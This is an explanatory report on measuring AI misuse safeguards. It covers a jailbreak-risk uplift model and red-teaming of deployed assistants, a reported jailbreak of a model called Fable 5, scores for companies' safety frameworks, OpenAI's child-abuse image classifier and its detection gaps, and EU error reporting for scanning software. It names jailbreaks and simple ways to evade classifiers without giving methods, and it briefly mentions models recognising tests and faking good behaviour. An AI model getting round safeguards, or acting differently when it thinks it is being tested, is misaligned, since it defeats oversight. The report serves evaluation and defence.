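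Even the measured input can be quite uncertain. Suppose the 100 hours came from a single successful jailbreak, as they did for Anthropic's exchange classifier. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the true average time to find one could be anywhere from 27 to almost 4,000 hours. With the other inputs unchanged, the assistant would add anywhere from practically no expected successes to 1.6.

### Signals that trigger a response

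Because one shared bypass can undo most of the benefit, an estimate made before release soon goes out of date. The imaginary company therefore keeps its red team working after launch, possibly as a permanent bug bounty, and feeds each new result into the uplift model. If the model predicts that risk will exceed T, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a continuous signal of risk, which lets a developer respond before harm occurs.

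Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and no patch works against it. With their example settings, the annual rate of harm took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A company that withdrew the assistant within a month would have acted in time. The settings were illustrative, so a real company would need to run the simulation with its own estimates.

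In the invented example, the bypass adds 1.75 expected successes a year. If its effect is immediate, it adds about 0.15 expected successes when the company responds after one month and about 0.9 when it responds after six. But the response time starts only when the company learns of the bypass. If a group keeps a jailbreak secret and the red team doesn't find it, the estimate stays at 0.5 while the group uses the assistant freely.

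A month is also too long for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to search for software vulnerabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon found a jailbreak that allowed such searches, which reportedly prompted the US government to act. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic disabled the model for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government to develop a new system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and restored access on 1 July.

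The model was offline for 19 days, well within the imaginary company's month. But a government order triggered the shutdown, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. In the uplift model's terms, Anthropic was claiming that the added chance of success was close to zero. The order gave no details of the government's concern.

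Anthropic has since published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, noting that no agreed framework exists. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it opened a programme on HackerOne for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme could provide the kind of continuing signal that Clymer and colleagues recommend. An agreed severity scale would help a developer decide which reports need an urgent response, though the developer would still need to estimate how many people might use each jailbreak.

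### Is the precision false?

Critics can object that a figure such as 0.5 expected successes looks like a measurement but is mostly guesswork. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues stated the threshold in words rather than numbers in their own safety case. They write that connecting test results to a numerical threshold would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

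The invented example supports the objection. Suppose experts could be wrong in either direction by a factor of ten about the number of attackers and by a factor of five about the added chance of success. The expected number of successes could then be anywhere from 0.01 to 25 a year. The threshold of one lies well inside that range, and further red-teaming would not narrow the range because it measures neither input.

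The estimate rises from 0.5 to 4 if the company uses cautious values throughout, doubling the number of attackers, the added chance of success and the share who persist. That is higher than the original estimate for an assistant with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

In reply, they argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, although they call their own a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A company that releases an assistant has to assume something about how many people would misuse it, even if it never writes the number down. If it writes its assumptions down, a criminologist can challenge the 500 attackers, a biologist can challenge the 0.5 percentage points, and the company can replace either number when better evidence arrives. Goemans and colleagues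 agree that explicit reasoning reveals specific points of disagreement, so they mainly dispute whether to multiply the assumptions into a single figure.

The reply is convincing for comparisons. When the share of attackers who give up falls from 80% to 10%, the added risk becomes 4.5 times as large, whatever the number of attackers or their chance of success. The company can use that result to compare two filters or to decide how urgently to fix a bypass. To claim that the risk is below T, it needs the absolute figure, and the objection still applies to that figure unless the estimate is below T by more than the experts' uncertainty.

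The numerical uncertainty estimate also doesn't account for mistakes in the argument's structure. Much of the evidence in the imaginary case is expert assessment, including the evidence that the requests are representative and that no other route to harm matters. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training it, so their list of routes to harm may be incomplete when they write it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, calls for careful attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

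Some of the evidence is also dated. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that the assistant would behave the same way in tests and in deployment, partly on the grounds that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. Evaluators now worry that models may recognise tests, so a developer who reused this safety case would need new evidence for that claim.

### What developers publish

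Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks from 0% to 100% against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

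Several of the criteria correspond closely to parts of the imaginary company's safety case.

| Part of the safety case | Best score | What the frameworks contained |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk, as probability and severity | 10% | No company stated one |
| Measurable target for misuse safeguards | 10% | No company set one, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% |
| Proof that the safeguards meet their target | 25% | Six companies described some testing or review |
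| Outside verification of the safeguards | 25% | OpenAI and G42 described it, but as optional |
| Argument that the thresholds keep risk tolerable | 50% | Google DeepMind gave the most reasoning, mainly about security |
| Commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | 50% | Four companies made partial or qualified commitments |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all scored 25% on proof that safeguards are sufficient, and no company scored higher. A score of 25% means that a framework partly addresses the criterion, with little detail. For example, Anthropic committed to stress-testing its safeguards, and OpenAI listed tests it might use.

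Some companies did specify what they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither said what probability of such an event it would accept, so an outsider could not work out a threshold like T from these definitions.

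The scores measure written commitments, and a company's actual evidence may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and system cards, so Anthropic's bounty results and OpenAI's tests of its biology monitors did not count. They also checked whether a framework described a process, without judging how well the process would work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

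Still, the companies could do better by adopting each other's practices. A framework that used the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But none of the twelve offered a good example of measurable safeguard targets.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the gap remained. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index drew on SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, but its own panel did the grading, so its letter grades are not comparable with the earlier percentages. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute concluded that the published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It urged each of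 the top four companies to make its thresholds measurable or quantitative.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues finished scoring. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's main reason, which is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down.

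These pledges mostly concerned the development of new models, while the imaginary company promises to restrict one already on sale. But both require a company to accept a commercial loss when its own estimate crosses a threshold. The simulation's three-month margin is useful only if the company would really withdraw the assistant while its competitors kept selling theirs.

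## OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images, where some tests are illegal

The hypothetical company in the safety case could pay red-teamers to get forbidden answers from its assistant and measure how long they took. A company trying to stop its products from generating images of child sexual abuse cannot copy that test directly, because a successful attack could itself be a crime. Possessing such images is illegal in most of the world, and creating them is also illegal in the United States.

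On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse images, along with a model card, a document that describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it fails. Companies have used similar classifiers for years without publishing figures on how well they perform. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software and was one of OpenAI's partners at the launch, calls OpenAI's model card the first for any classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

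### What the classifier is for

Companies look for known abuse images by hash matching. Software reduces each uploaded picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures people have already verified as abusive. Hash matching cannot find new abuse images, because their fingerprints are not on the list. A classifier can detect them because it estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse.

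OpenAI's classifier gives each image a score, which reviewers use to decide what to look at first. A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers the tool free to organisations it has vetted. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that runs the main reporting hub. NCMEC also helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier.

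A person is supposed to check each flag, so a false flag mostly wastes a reviewer's time. That still matters, because reviewers have limited hours and the work can harm their mental health.

### Ground truth from past cases

For the offline test, which uses stored images, OpenAI needed examples with known verdicts. Its partnership with NCMEC let it train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Because these examples come from real abuse, they are a stronger basis for testing than the synthetic labels OpenAI used for the topical classifier in ChatGPT agent.

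Past cases are a biased sample, though, because they include only what somebody found and reported. ROOST cautions that figures from NCMEC and similar hotlines reflect detection and reporting rates, not the true volume of abuse. If older tools and human moderators often miss a certain kind of image, few of those images will be among the past cases. A new classifier could then miss nearly all images of that kind in real use with little effect on its test score.

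Training and test images from the same organisation may also resemble each other more than they resemble the uploads on a particular website. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers developed on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform quite differently. The people who control the British collection could run OpenAI's classifier on it and release only the totals. This would show how well the classifier works on material from elsewhere without anyone having to hand over an image.

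Researchers can test an ordinary detector of AI-generated images against a new image generator by producing thousands of examples overnight. They cannot legally do this for child abuse images, so they would have to wait until offenders had made such images and someone had found them. The test set therefore lags behind the newest generators, and a good result on last year's synthetic images may not hold for this year's.

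### Unequal detection

OpenAI broke the offline results down by the children's estimated age, race and sex. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images of children tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups.

These percentages are recall, meaning the share of abuse images with each tag that the classifier detected. The difference looks even larger in the miss rates. The classifier missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black, which is two and a half to four times the 10% to 16% it missed in the other groups.

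Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the samples were tiny. Even if the test had included only 31 images tagged as Black, of which the classifier caught 19, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 76%, entirely below the lowest figure for any other group.

The cause is harder to establish. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or those images may have been darker or of lower quality. The tags could also poorly reflect what the software responds to, because American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. They want OpenAI to investigate the gap and demonstrate an improvement.

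A gap like this also means that recall will differ between services. If recall averaged 87% for all the other groups combined, the classifier would catch about 84% of abuse images on a service where a tenth of them show Black children, but only 74% where half do. ROOST adds that the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children. A service that knows about these weaknesses can lower its threshold or send more borderline images to reviewers, but this will produce more false flags.

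### The comparison on real uploads

An offline test with many abusive images cannot show how many flags a reviewer will face on an ordinary day. OpenAI therefore also evaluated the classifier online, on images that users had uploaded, and compared it with its existing tool. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

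The last figure, "twice as likely", follows from the other two, so it adds no further evidence. Suppose the existing tool flags 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are abusive, and the new classifier flags 5,200, of which about 1,000 are abusive. Precision rises from 10% to 19.2%, a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The factor would be the same for any starting numbers.

Some news outlets misreported the 48% figure. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes it as a fall in the number of images falsely flagged. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI annuncia un tool per rilevare i CSAM* makes the same mistake and also says that the classifier found more abuse images than other tools. OpenAI claimed only that it found about as many.

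The 48% fall is in all flags, both correct and false. If the number of correct flags stayed the same, the whole reduction came from false flags, so those fell by more than 48%. The exact fraction is 0.48 / (1 − p), where p is the existing tool's precision.

| Existing tool's precision | New classifier's precision | Fall in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 19.2% | 53.3% |
| 30% | 57.7% | 68.6% |

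If abuse is very rare among the existing tool's flags, the mistake hardly matters. If it is common, the outlets have understated the improvement.

They also disagree about who measured the 48%. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes it to early testing with partners. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, attributes it to OpenAI's internal evaluations, which fits Newsroom America's account. A result from several independent companies would be better evidence that the saving carries over to other services. As it stands, the 48% depends on OpenAI's own traffic and on how well its existing tool worked, so a company with a better tool would save less.

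### The images that neither tool flagged

Both tools examined the same uploads, so the total number of abusive images was the same for both. If they found equal numbers of these images, their recall was equal, but the comparison does not show whether it was high or low.

Suppose the two tools in the example above found the same 1,000 abusive images. If the uploads contained another 100 that neither tool flagged, recall was 91%. If they contained another 9,000, recall was 10%. OpenAI would report the same 48% and the same precision in both cases, because reviewers confirm or reject only the images that a tool has flagged.

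The two tools may also have found different images. If only 600 of the 1,000 were the same, each tool missed 400 that the other caught, and a company that ran both would find 1,400. A high overlap could mean either that the tools catch nearly everything or that they miss the same images, as two AI filters can when some attacks are hard for both to detect.

In September 2025 OpenAI was using a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-safety technology, to look for new abuse images among its uploads. Press accounts of the comparison do not identify the existing tool, so it is unclear whether the result applies to Thorn's classifier.

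### What three partners found

Three companies with early access also reported results to OpenAI. Newsroom America gives one figure from each:

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

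El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* presents the 72% as the share of all alerts that reviewers confirmed, without mentioning fal or that the figure covers only high-confidence flags. Any classifier with meaningful scores will look more precise if only its highest-scoring flags are counted. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 images, of which 250 are abusive, and the 100 with the highest scores include 72 of these. Its precision is 72% on the high-confidence flags and 25% on all of them. A company that reviewed only the high-confidence flags would find fewer than a third of the abusive images that the classifier had flagged.

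The accounts give percentages but not the number of flagged images they are based on. The 95% confidence interval would be about 58% to 83% if fal's reviewers checked 50 images, and 69% to 75% if they checked 1,000. The 72% also counts only new abuse images. If some of the remaining 28% were abuse images that investigators already knew about, the classifier's precision for abuse material of any kind was higher than 72%.

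Invideo AI's figure only approximates precision, because a ban depends on company policy as well as on the image. A moderator might decide not to ban a user who uploaded an abusive image to report it, or might ban a user for something else in the same case. SafetyKit's 90% is the only recall figure of the three. It applies to drawings and animations, which may be easier or harder to recognise than photographs, and only to cases that SafetyKit had some other way of identifying.

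Precision on real material can be far lower than at any of these companies. In 2025 Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models, and it filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected abuse material with NCMEC. After human review, it verified 4,376 of these, or 0.4%, and retracted the rest. Amazon's case is an example of what can happen when a company reports its flags before anybody has checked them, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's classifier, because Amazon was scanning a different kind of material.

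None of these figures measures how much abuse the classifier prevents. Alongside the classifier, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. ChatGPT deletes the conversation, directs the person to specialist help and pauses the account for 24 hours. OpenAI could count how many of these people try again after the pause, but not how many of those who don't have moved to another service.

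### Tests that would be crimes

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) argues that the American ban on possessing or creating child sexual abuse material also makes it illegal to red-team AI models with such material, even if it is simulated. This is the company's own reading of the law, published in support of changing it. But the problem is real, because a red-teamer can only show that an image generator's safeguards can fail by getting it to produce an illegal image.

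The ban is less of an obstacle for a classifier that only has to recognise existing images, as the test on NCMEC's data shows, but it is still a serious obstacle to adversarial testing. Finding out how much an image must change before the classifier stops flagging it requires abuse images, so OpenAI could not invite hundreds of strangers to attack this classifier, as Anthropic could with its weapons filter. The offline and online results therefore include no measure of the effort needed to evade the classifier, such as the seven hours the AI Security Institute needed to break one developer's biological safeguards. Offenders already have the material and are breaking the law anyway, so they can experiment as much as they like.

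One substitute is to test with legal material that resembles the illegal material. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes detection tools that work this way, combining a nudity detector with software that estimates age. Developers can build and test both parts without abuse images. But such tools miss abuse in which the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit, and a test built from the same two parts would not reveal this.

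Developers can test an image generator in a similar way, by checking whether it will draw a harmless combination that its filter is set to forbid, such as a child wearing glasses. If the filter fails this test, it may well fail to block abuse images too. Passing is less informative, because people who want abuse images will try much harder, and use more coded language, than anyone who wants a picture of a child in glasses. A developer could also test the filter on written requests with the generator switched off. This would show which requests the filter recognises, but not what the generator would have drawn in response to those it missed.

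Another substitute is to leave the testing to an organisation that can lawfully hold the material, such as NCMEC. It can measure recall on real abuse images, which no proxy can do. But outsiders cannot inspect the images or check the labels, so they must trust the organisation and the developer. NCMEC also helped to design the classifier, which makes it less independent than a government institute that tries to break a finished product. A stored collection also does not adapt to the classifier, as people trying to evade it would. NCMEC might be able to crop, compress or recolour its images and run them again, if its legal permission extends that far, but this would imitate only the simplest forms of evasion.

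Partner trials also avoid the legal problem, because the images are already on the partner's service and the partner has a process for reviewing and reporting them. These trials give the most realistic evidence of precision. But the partner's reviewers, like OpenAI's own, see only what the classifier flags, and if users don't know about a trial, it can't show how they would adapt to the classifier.

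Thorn lists child-safety red-teaming among its services for AI companies, so specialists presumably consider some form of it lawful. Without a published method, outsiders cannot tell whether it involves attempts to produce abuse images or only proxies for them.

A law could instead authorise particular testers. OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act. OpenAI says the bill would give clear legal protection to responsible efforts to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate harmful AI-generated content. That description does not explicitly include red-teaming, so it is unclear whether the bill would protect someone who deliberately made a model produce an abuse image. A state law also could not protect a tester from federal prosecution.

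The case for authorised testing is that developers otherwise learn about some failures only after offenders have exploited them. The main argument against it is that the tests would create more of the material the ban is meant to suppress, some of it possibly resembling real children, and that a loosely written exemption could give offenders an excuse. A narrow law could reduce these risks by naming the testers, confining the work to sealed computers and requiring them to destroy the images. Testers could then publish how long it took to defeat a safeguard without publishing the method. These tests would measure how well the safeguard resists attack, but not how many abuse images it misses among ordinary uploads.

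### The call for model cards

In April 2026, seven months before OpenAI published its card, François and colleagues called it an "open secret" that nobody could say how well child-safety algorithms work. Fewer than five companies sold classifiers for new abuse images, and customers often could not find out even whether a product had been trained on real abuse material or on proxies. As a result, some organisations set their thresholds wrongly and others gave up on the tools. In the European Union, where companies have to report on the errors of such software, the lack of technical information had halted several child-safety programmes.

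They attributed the lack of published results partly to the market. Makers of general AI models compete for users and gain trust by publishing their results, but a customer who needs an abuse classifier has few alternatives and finds it costly to switch. The first company to publish also risks criticism, and perhaps lawsuits, while its competitors reveal nothing.

OpenAI's card answered many of the questions they had raised.

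| Question in April | Answer in November |
|---|---|
| Did the model learn from confirmed abuse material or does it use proxies? | It learned from access-controlled data from past cases |
| How well does it perform on photographs and on AI-generated images? | OpenAI reported results for both |
| Do errors vary with age and gender? | OpenAI reported results by estimated age and sex |
| Do errors vary with skin tone? | OpenAI reported results by racial category, which is not the same thing |
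| Does it perform differently on video? | OpenAI had not tested video |

Three of the five April authors, François, Mitchell and Matias, joined Rodriguez and Shen to assess the card in November. They concluded that publishing it "does advance child safety", because organisations now had the information to choose thresholds and decide where to add human review. They praised OpenAI for revealing the low detection rate for Black children and called the rate itself a serious concern. François works at ROOST, which had built the classifier into its own review software for the launch, so she was not a neutral judge. But their conclusion is mostly about OpenAI's openness, and readers can agree with it even if they doubt that the classifier works well.

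Customers also can't tell whether another product would work better. Rodriguez and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect similar racial gaps in other classifiers, but the companies that make them have published no results to compare. A customer who switched to a competitor because of the 61.3% might get a tool that catches even fewer images of Black children.

A fair comparison would require running all the classifiers on the same images, with the same labels and at the same false-positive rate. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks of this kind, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of detection tools under Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow. An organisation that lawfully holds abuse images would have to run the comparison and keep the test images secret from the developers, so that nobody could train a classifier on them.

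## Europe's reporting rules for abuse-detection software

Customers cannot compare OpenAI's abuse classifier with its competitors, because the other makers have published no results. Since 2022, the European Union has required messaging companies that scan for abuse material to report their error rates every year. These rates come from real use, but the companies calculated them in such different ways that customers can learn little from them about whose software works better.

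### A temporary exemption with conditions

EU privacy rules normally forbid companies to scan private messages. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary regulation that exempts messaging and webmail services from part of these rules so that they can voluntarily scan for child abuse material. *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the European Commission's second report on how the regulation works, describes the conditions. Companies must keep errors as low as possible, have people oversee the software, and let users complain. Each year they must publish the number and proportion of false positives for each technology they use. National governments must supply the number of reports received, children identified and offenders convicted.

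On 26 March 2026, shortly before the exemption was due to expire, members of the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). It lapsed on 3 April. In July, 314 members voted to reject a revived version and 276 voted to keep it, but rejection at that stage required 361 votes (IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*). National governments gave the revived version final approval on 23 July (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

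At the end of 2026 the exemption applies again and will last until 3 April 2028 unless a permanent law replaces it sooner. Companies must still report on their scanning. The exemption no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

### Known images and new ones

Some hash-matching tools find only exact copies of known abuse images, while others also recognise cropped or resized copies. Detecting new images requires a classifier.

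The best-known matching tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The European Commission cites an estimate, based on testing, that PhotoDNA produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, so at that rate it would expect about one false match every five years.

Google's reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 European items that its matching software flagged in 2023. If the software had confused different pictures at PhotoDNA's estimated rate of one in 50 billion, Google would have had to scan about 900 billion items to get 18 false matches. More likely, most of the matches were correct but the reviewers did not consider the listed pictures illegal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) notes that the EU has no common list of fingerprints of pictures confirmed as illegal there, and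 that American and European definitions differ. A test of the matching software alone would not show whether the listed pictures are illegal.

For new images, the Commission relies on a statement by Thorn that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But precision also depends on the share of scanned images that are abusive, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 99% precision only if that share is at least 9%. Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it scanned as abuse material. If that were the true share, a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about 370 false flags for each correct one. The true share is probably higher, since Microsoft cannot count what it missed, but it would have to be more than 30,000 times higher to reach 9%.

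Reviewers can check precision on new images by judging the ones the software flags. In late 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers confirmed 25 new abuse images this way. Wilde (2026), in *One Law, Two Problems*, argues that accuracy on new images cannot be checked at all, because there is no "answer sheet" for pictures nobody has seen before. Her argument goes too far for precision, but it is much stronger for recall, because nobody knows how many new abuse images the software missed.

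More than 800 scientists and researchers told the European Parliament that current tools cannot reliably detect either kind of material across hundreds of millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). In March, before the exemption lapsed, the Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images and material that users or trusted organisations had flagged.

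### What the companies reported

Five companies submitted reports for 2023 and 2024. Yubo, a social app, was the only one to report on grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected, as a share of all matches |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions it reversed, as a share of appeals |
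| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items it restored after appeals, as a share of all items it acted on |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | It had too little data to calculate a rate |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |

Meta's rates look better than Google's, but Google counted flags that its own reviewers rejected, while Meta counted only decisions it reversed after users appealed. LinkedIn reported 0%, but it received no appeals, so its rate is undefined. Yubo's software had the harder task of interpreting conversations, and Yubo's moderators may sometimes have taken no action for reasons other than a mistaken flag.

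None of these figures is a false-positive rate in the usual sense. To calculate one, the Commission would need to know how many items each company scanned. Only LinkedIn gave that number for Europe; Microsoft gave a worldwide total.

Even within one company, the choice of method changes the error rate. Someone could quote any of three percentages as Google's error rate for 2024. Google's reviewers rejected 0.54% of its matches. Google also reinstated 19 accounts after appeals, which is 3.8% of the 503 accounts it reported for sending abuse material and 8.8% of the 216 appeals it received.

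### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of errors

Appeals data includes a wrong flag only if the user appeals and the company agrees. Suppose 2% of Meta's flags were wrong, 10% of the people affected appealed, and 60% of those won. Meta would then restore 0.12% of the flagged items, the rate it reported for 2024. It would report the same rate if only 0.12% of its flags were wrong and everyone affected appealed and won, even though the true error rate is almost 17 times as high in the first case.

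The figure also changes when people appeal more often. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Meta's decisions that users appealed rose from 0.4% to 7.1%. The share of all items that Meta restored rose from 0.056% to 0.32%, while the success rate of appeals fell from 12.8% to 4.6%. Because different people may have been appealing, the rise in restored items is not good evidence that the software got worse, and the lower success rate is not good evidence that it improved.

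Human review can hide the software's errors too. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers examined 75 European files as potential abuse material and confirmed 31, so 59% of the suspicions were wrong or at least unconfirmed. LinkedIn's error rate based on appeals was 0% for the same period, because nobody appealed. If the reviewers cleared the other 44 files before LinkedIn acted on them, the files' owners had nothing to appeal. An error rate based on appeals therefore describes the software and the reviewers together. Microsoft reported no appeals but reversed decisions involving 34 items, so a count of successful appeals would have missed all of those reversals.

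A restored item is not always a software error, because a company might restore a picture after changing its policy or learning more about the context. The companies did not explain why they restored items, and the European Commission warned in 2023 that reversal rates do not necessarily match false positives in the statistical sense.

Appeals don't show how much abuse material the software misses, because users appeal only when a company flags their content. Google told the Commission that it monitors recall, but the Commission's reports give no figure for it. The number of detected images doesn't measure recall. Meta found 6.6 million abuse items in messages involving European users in 2022 and 1.5 million in 2024, but people may have sent less abuse material, the software may have missed more, or Meta may have scanned fewer messages. NCMEC, which receives the companies' reports, attributes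 a worldwide fall in reports partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material.

### What the Commission concluded

The European Commission concluded in 2025 that reviewers confirm the overwhelming majority of automatically flagged material. That fits Google's figures for known images better than Yubo's, since Yubo's moderators took no action in a fifth of flagged cases in 2023.

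The Commission also had to judge whether the exemption was proportionate, that is, whether the protection it gives children justifies the intrusion into other people's privacy. It found that the "available data are insufficient to provide a definitive answer", as it had in 2023. Both times it added that nothing indicated the exemption was disproportionate. That is weak support for scanning, because data this incomplete might not have revealed a problem even if there was one. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, criticises the EU's governments for trying to make the exemption permanent on this basis.

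The companies caused some of the gaps. They combined the results of all their technologies, so nobody could separate the results of matching from those of classification. They also did not use the standard reporting form that the Commission adopted in November 2024, arguing that it came too late in the reporting period.

The national figures were also hard to use. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, while Poland reported receiving 117. Portugal did not supply the number of reports or the number of children identified. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that all the convictions they listed had resulted from NCMEC reports, so the Commission could not link the other countries' convictions to scanning.

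The Commission nevertheless argues that voluntary scanning makes a significant contribution, because police identified thousands of children and companies removed millions of images. The number of children is weak evidence for this. Germany supplied 19,344 of the 22,473 children in the 2024 total, and its figure can include cases unrelated to the internet. Some other countries also counted children whom police may have found in other ways. Scanning probably helped to find many victims, but the statistics do not show how many.

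### What police and prosecutors do with the reports

What happens after a report is filed is a separate kind of evidence. Wilde, citing Markus Hartmann, who heads the cybercrime unit in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, writes that specialised prosecutors there declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because they concluded that the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked these people's accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material.

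In these cases the software may have classified every image correctly. The mistake was to treat the account's owner as the sender, which no test on stored images would reveal. Innocent people were still reported to the authorities, and a prosecutor had to read each file before dropping the case. The unit's thirteen prosecutors for this work completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

Calculating an error rate from the 2,300 cases would require the number of people reported to the prosecutors in the same year, which Wilde does not give. The 2025 caseload cannot serve as the denominator because it covers a different year and counts completed investigations, while the 2,300 cases never became investigations. The cases also do not show how often the software mistook a harmless picture for abuse.

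In the same unit's own research, experimental classifiers had false-positive rates of 5% to 7% on material that investigators had already seized. Wilde reports that classifiers used under such conditions even flag pictures of flowers. The researchers set their classifiers to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for searching a suspect's computer. A messaging company would need a much stricter threshold, so these rates don't apply to its service.

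An investigator may find a report unusable even if the software was right. NCMEC classed 51% of the reports it received in 2022 as "informational", because they contained too little information for an investigation or showed an image that many people had already reported. The European Commission notes that police may also combine several reports about one suspect, or find that an image is not criminal under national law. A company could make many of its reports more useful by including better account details, without changing its detection software.

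The number of cases also depends on how much time the police have. Denmark received 7,556 reports in 2022 and opened 2,474 cases. In 2024 it received 10,918 reports but opened only 2,097 cases, so the share that led to a case fell from 33% to 19%. The reports may have become less useful, or the police may already have been working at capacity. In Sweden, the number of police reports rose sharply in 2023 because officers went through a backlog of NCMEC reports dating back to 2018, not because the detection software had changed.

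Police and prosecutors see only what a company has flagged and sent on, so their records do not show what it missed either. The records are most useful for finding kinds of error the company did not anticipate, such as the hijacked accounts, and for estimating how much work its reports create for others.

### What a permanent law might require

In early December 2026, negotiators were still working on a permanent law. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament wanted to allow only targeted scanning with a judge's permission, and that the Commission and the national governments opposed this restriction. Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, proposed making the temporary exemption permanent, according to heise online's *Chat scanning*. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

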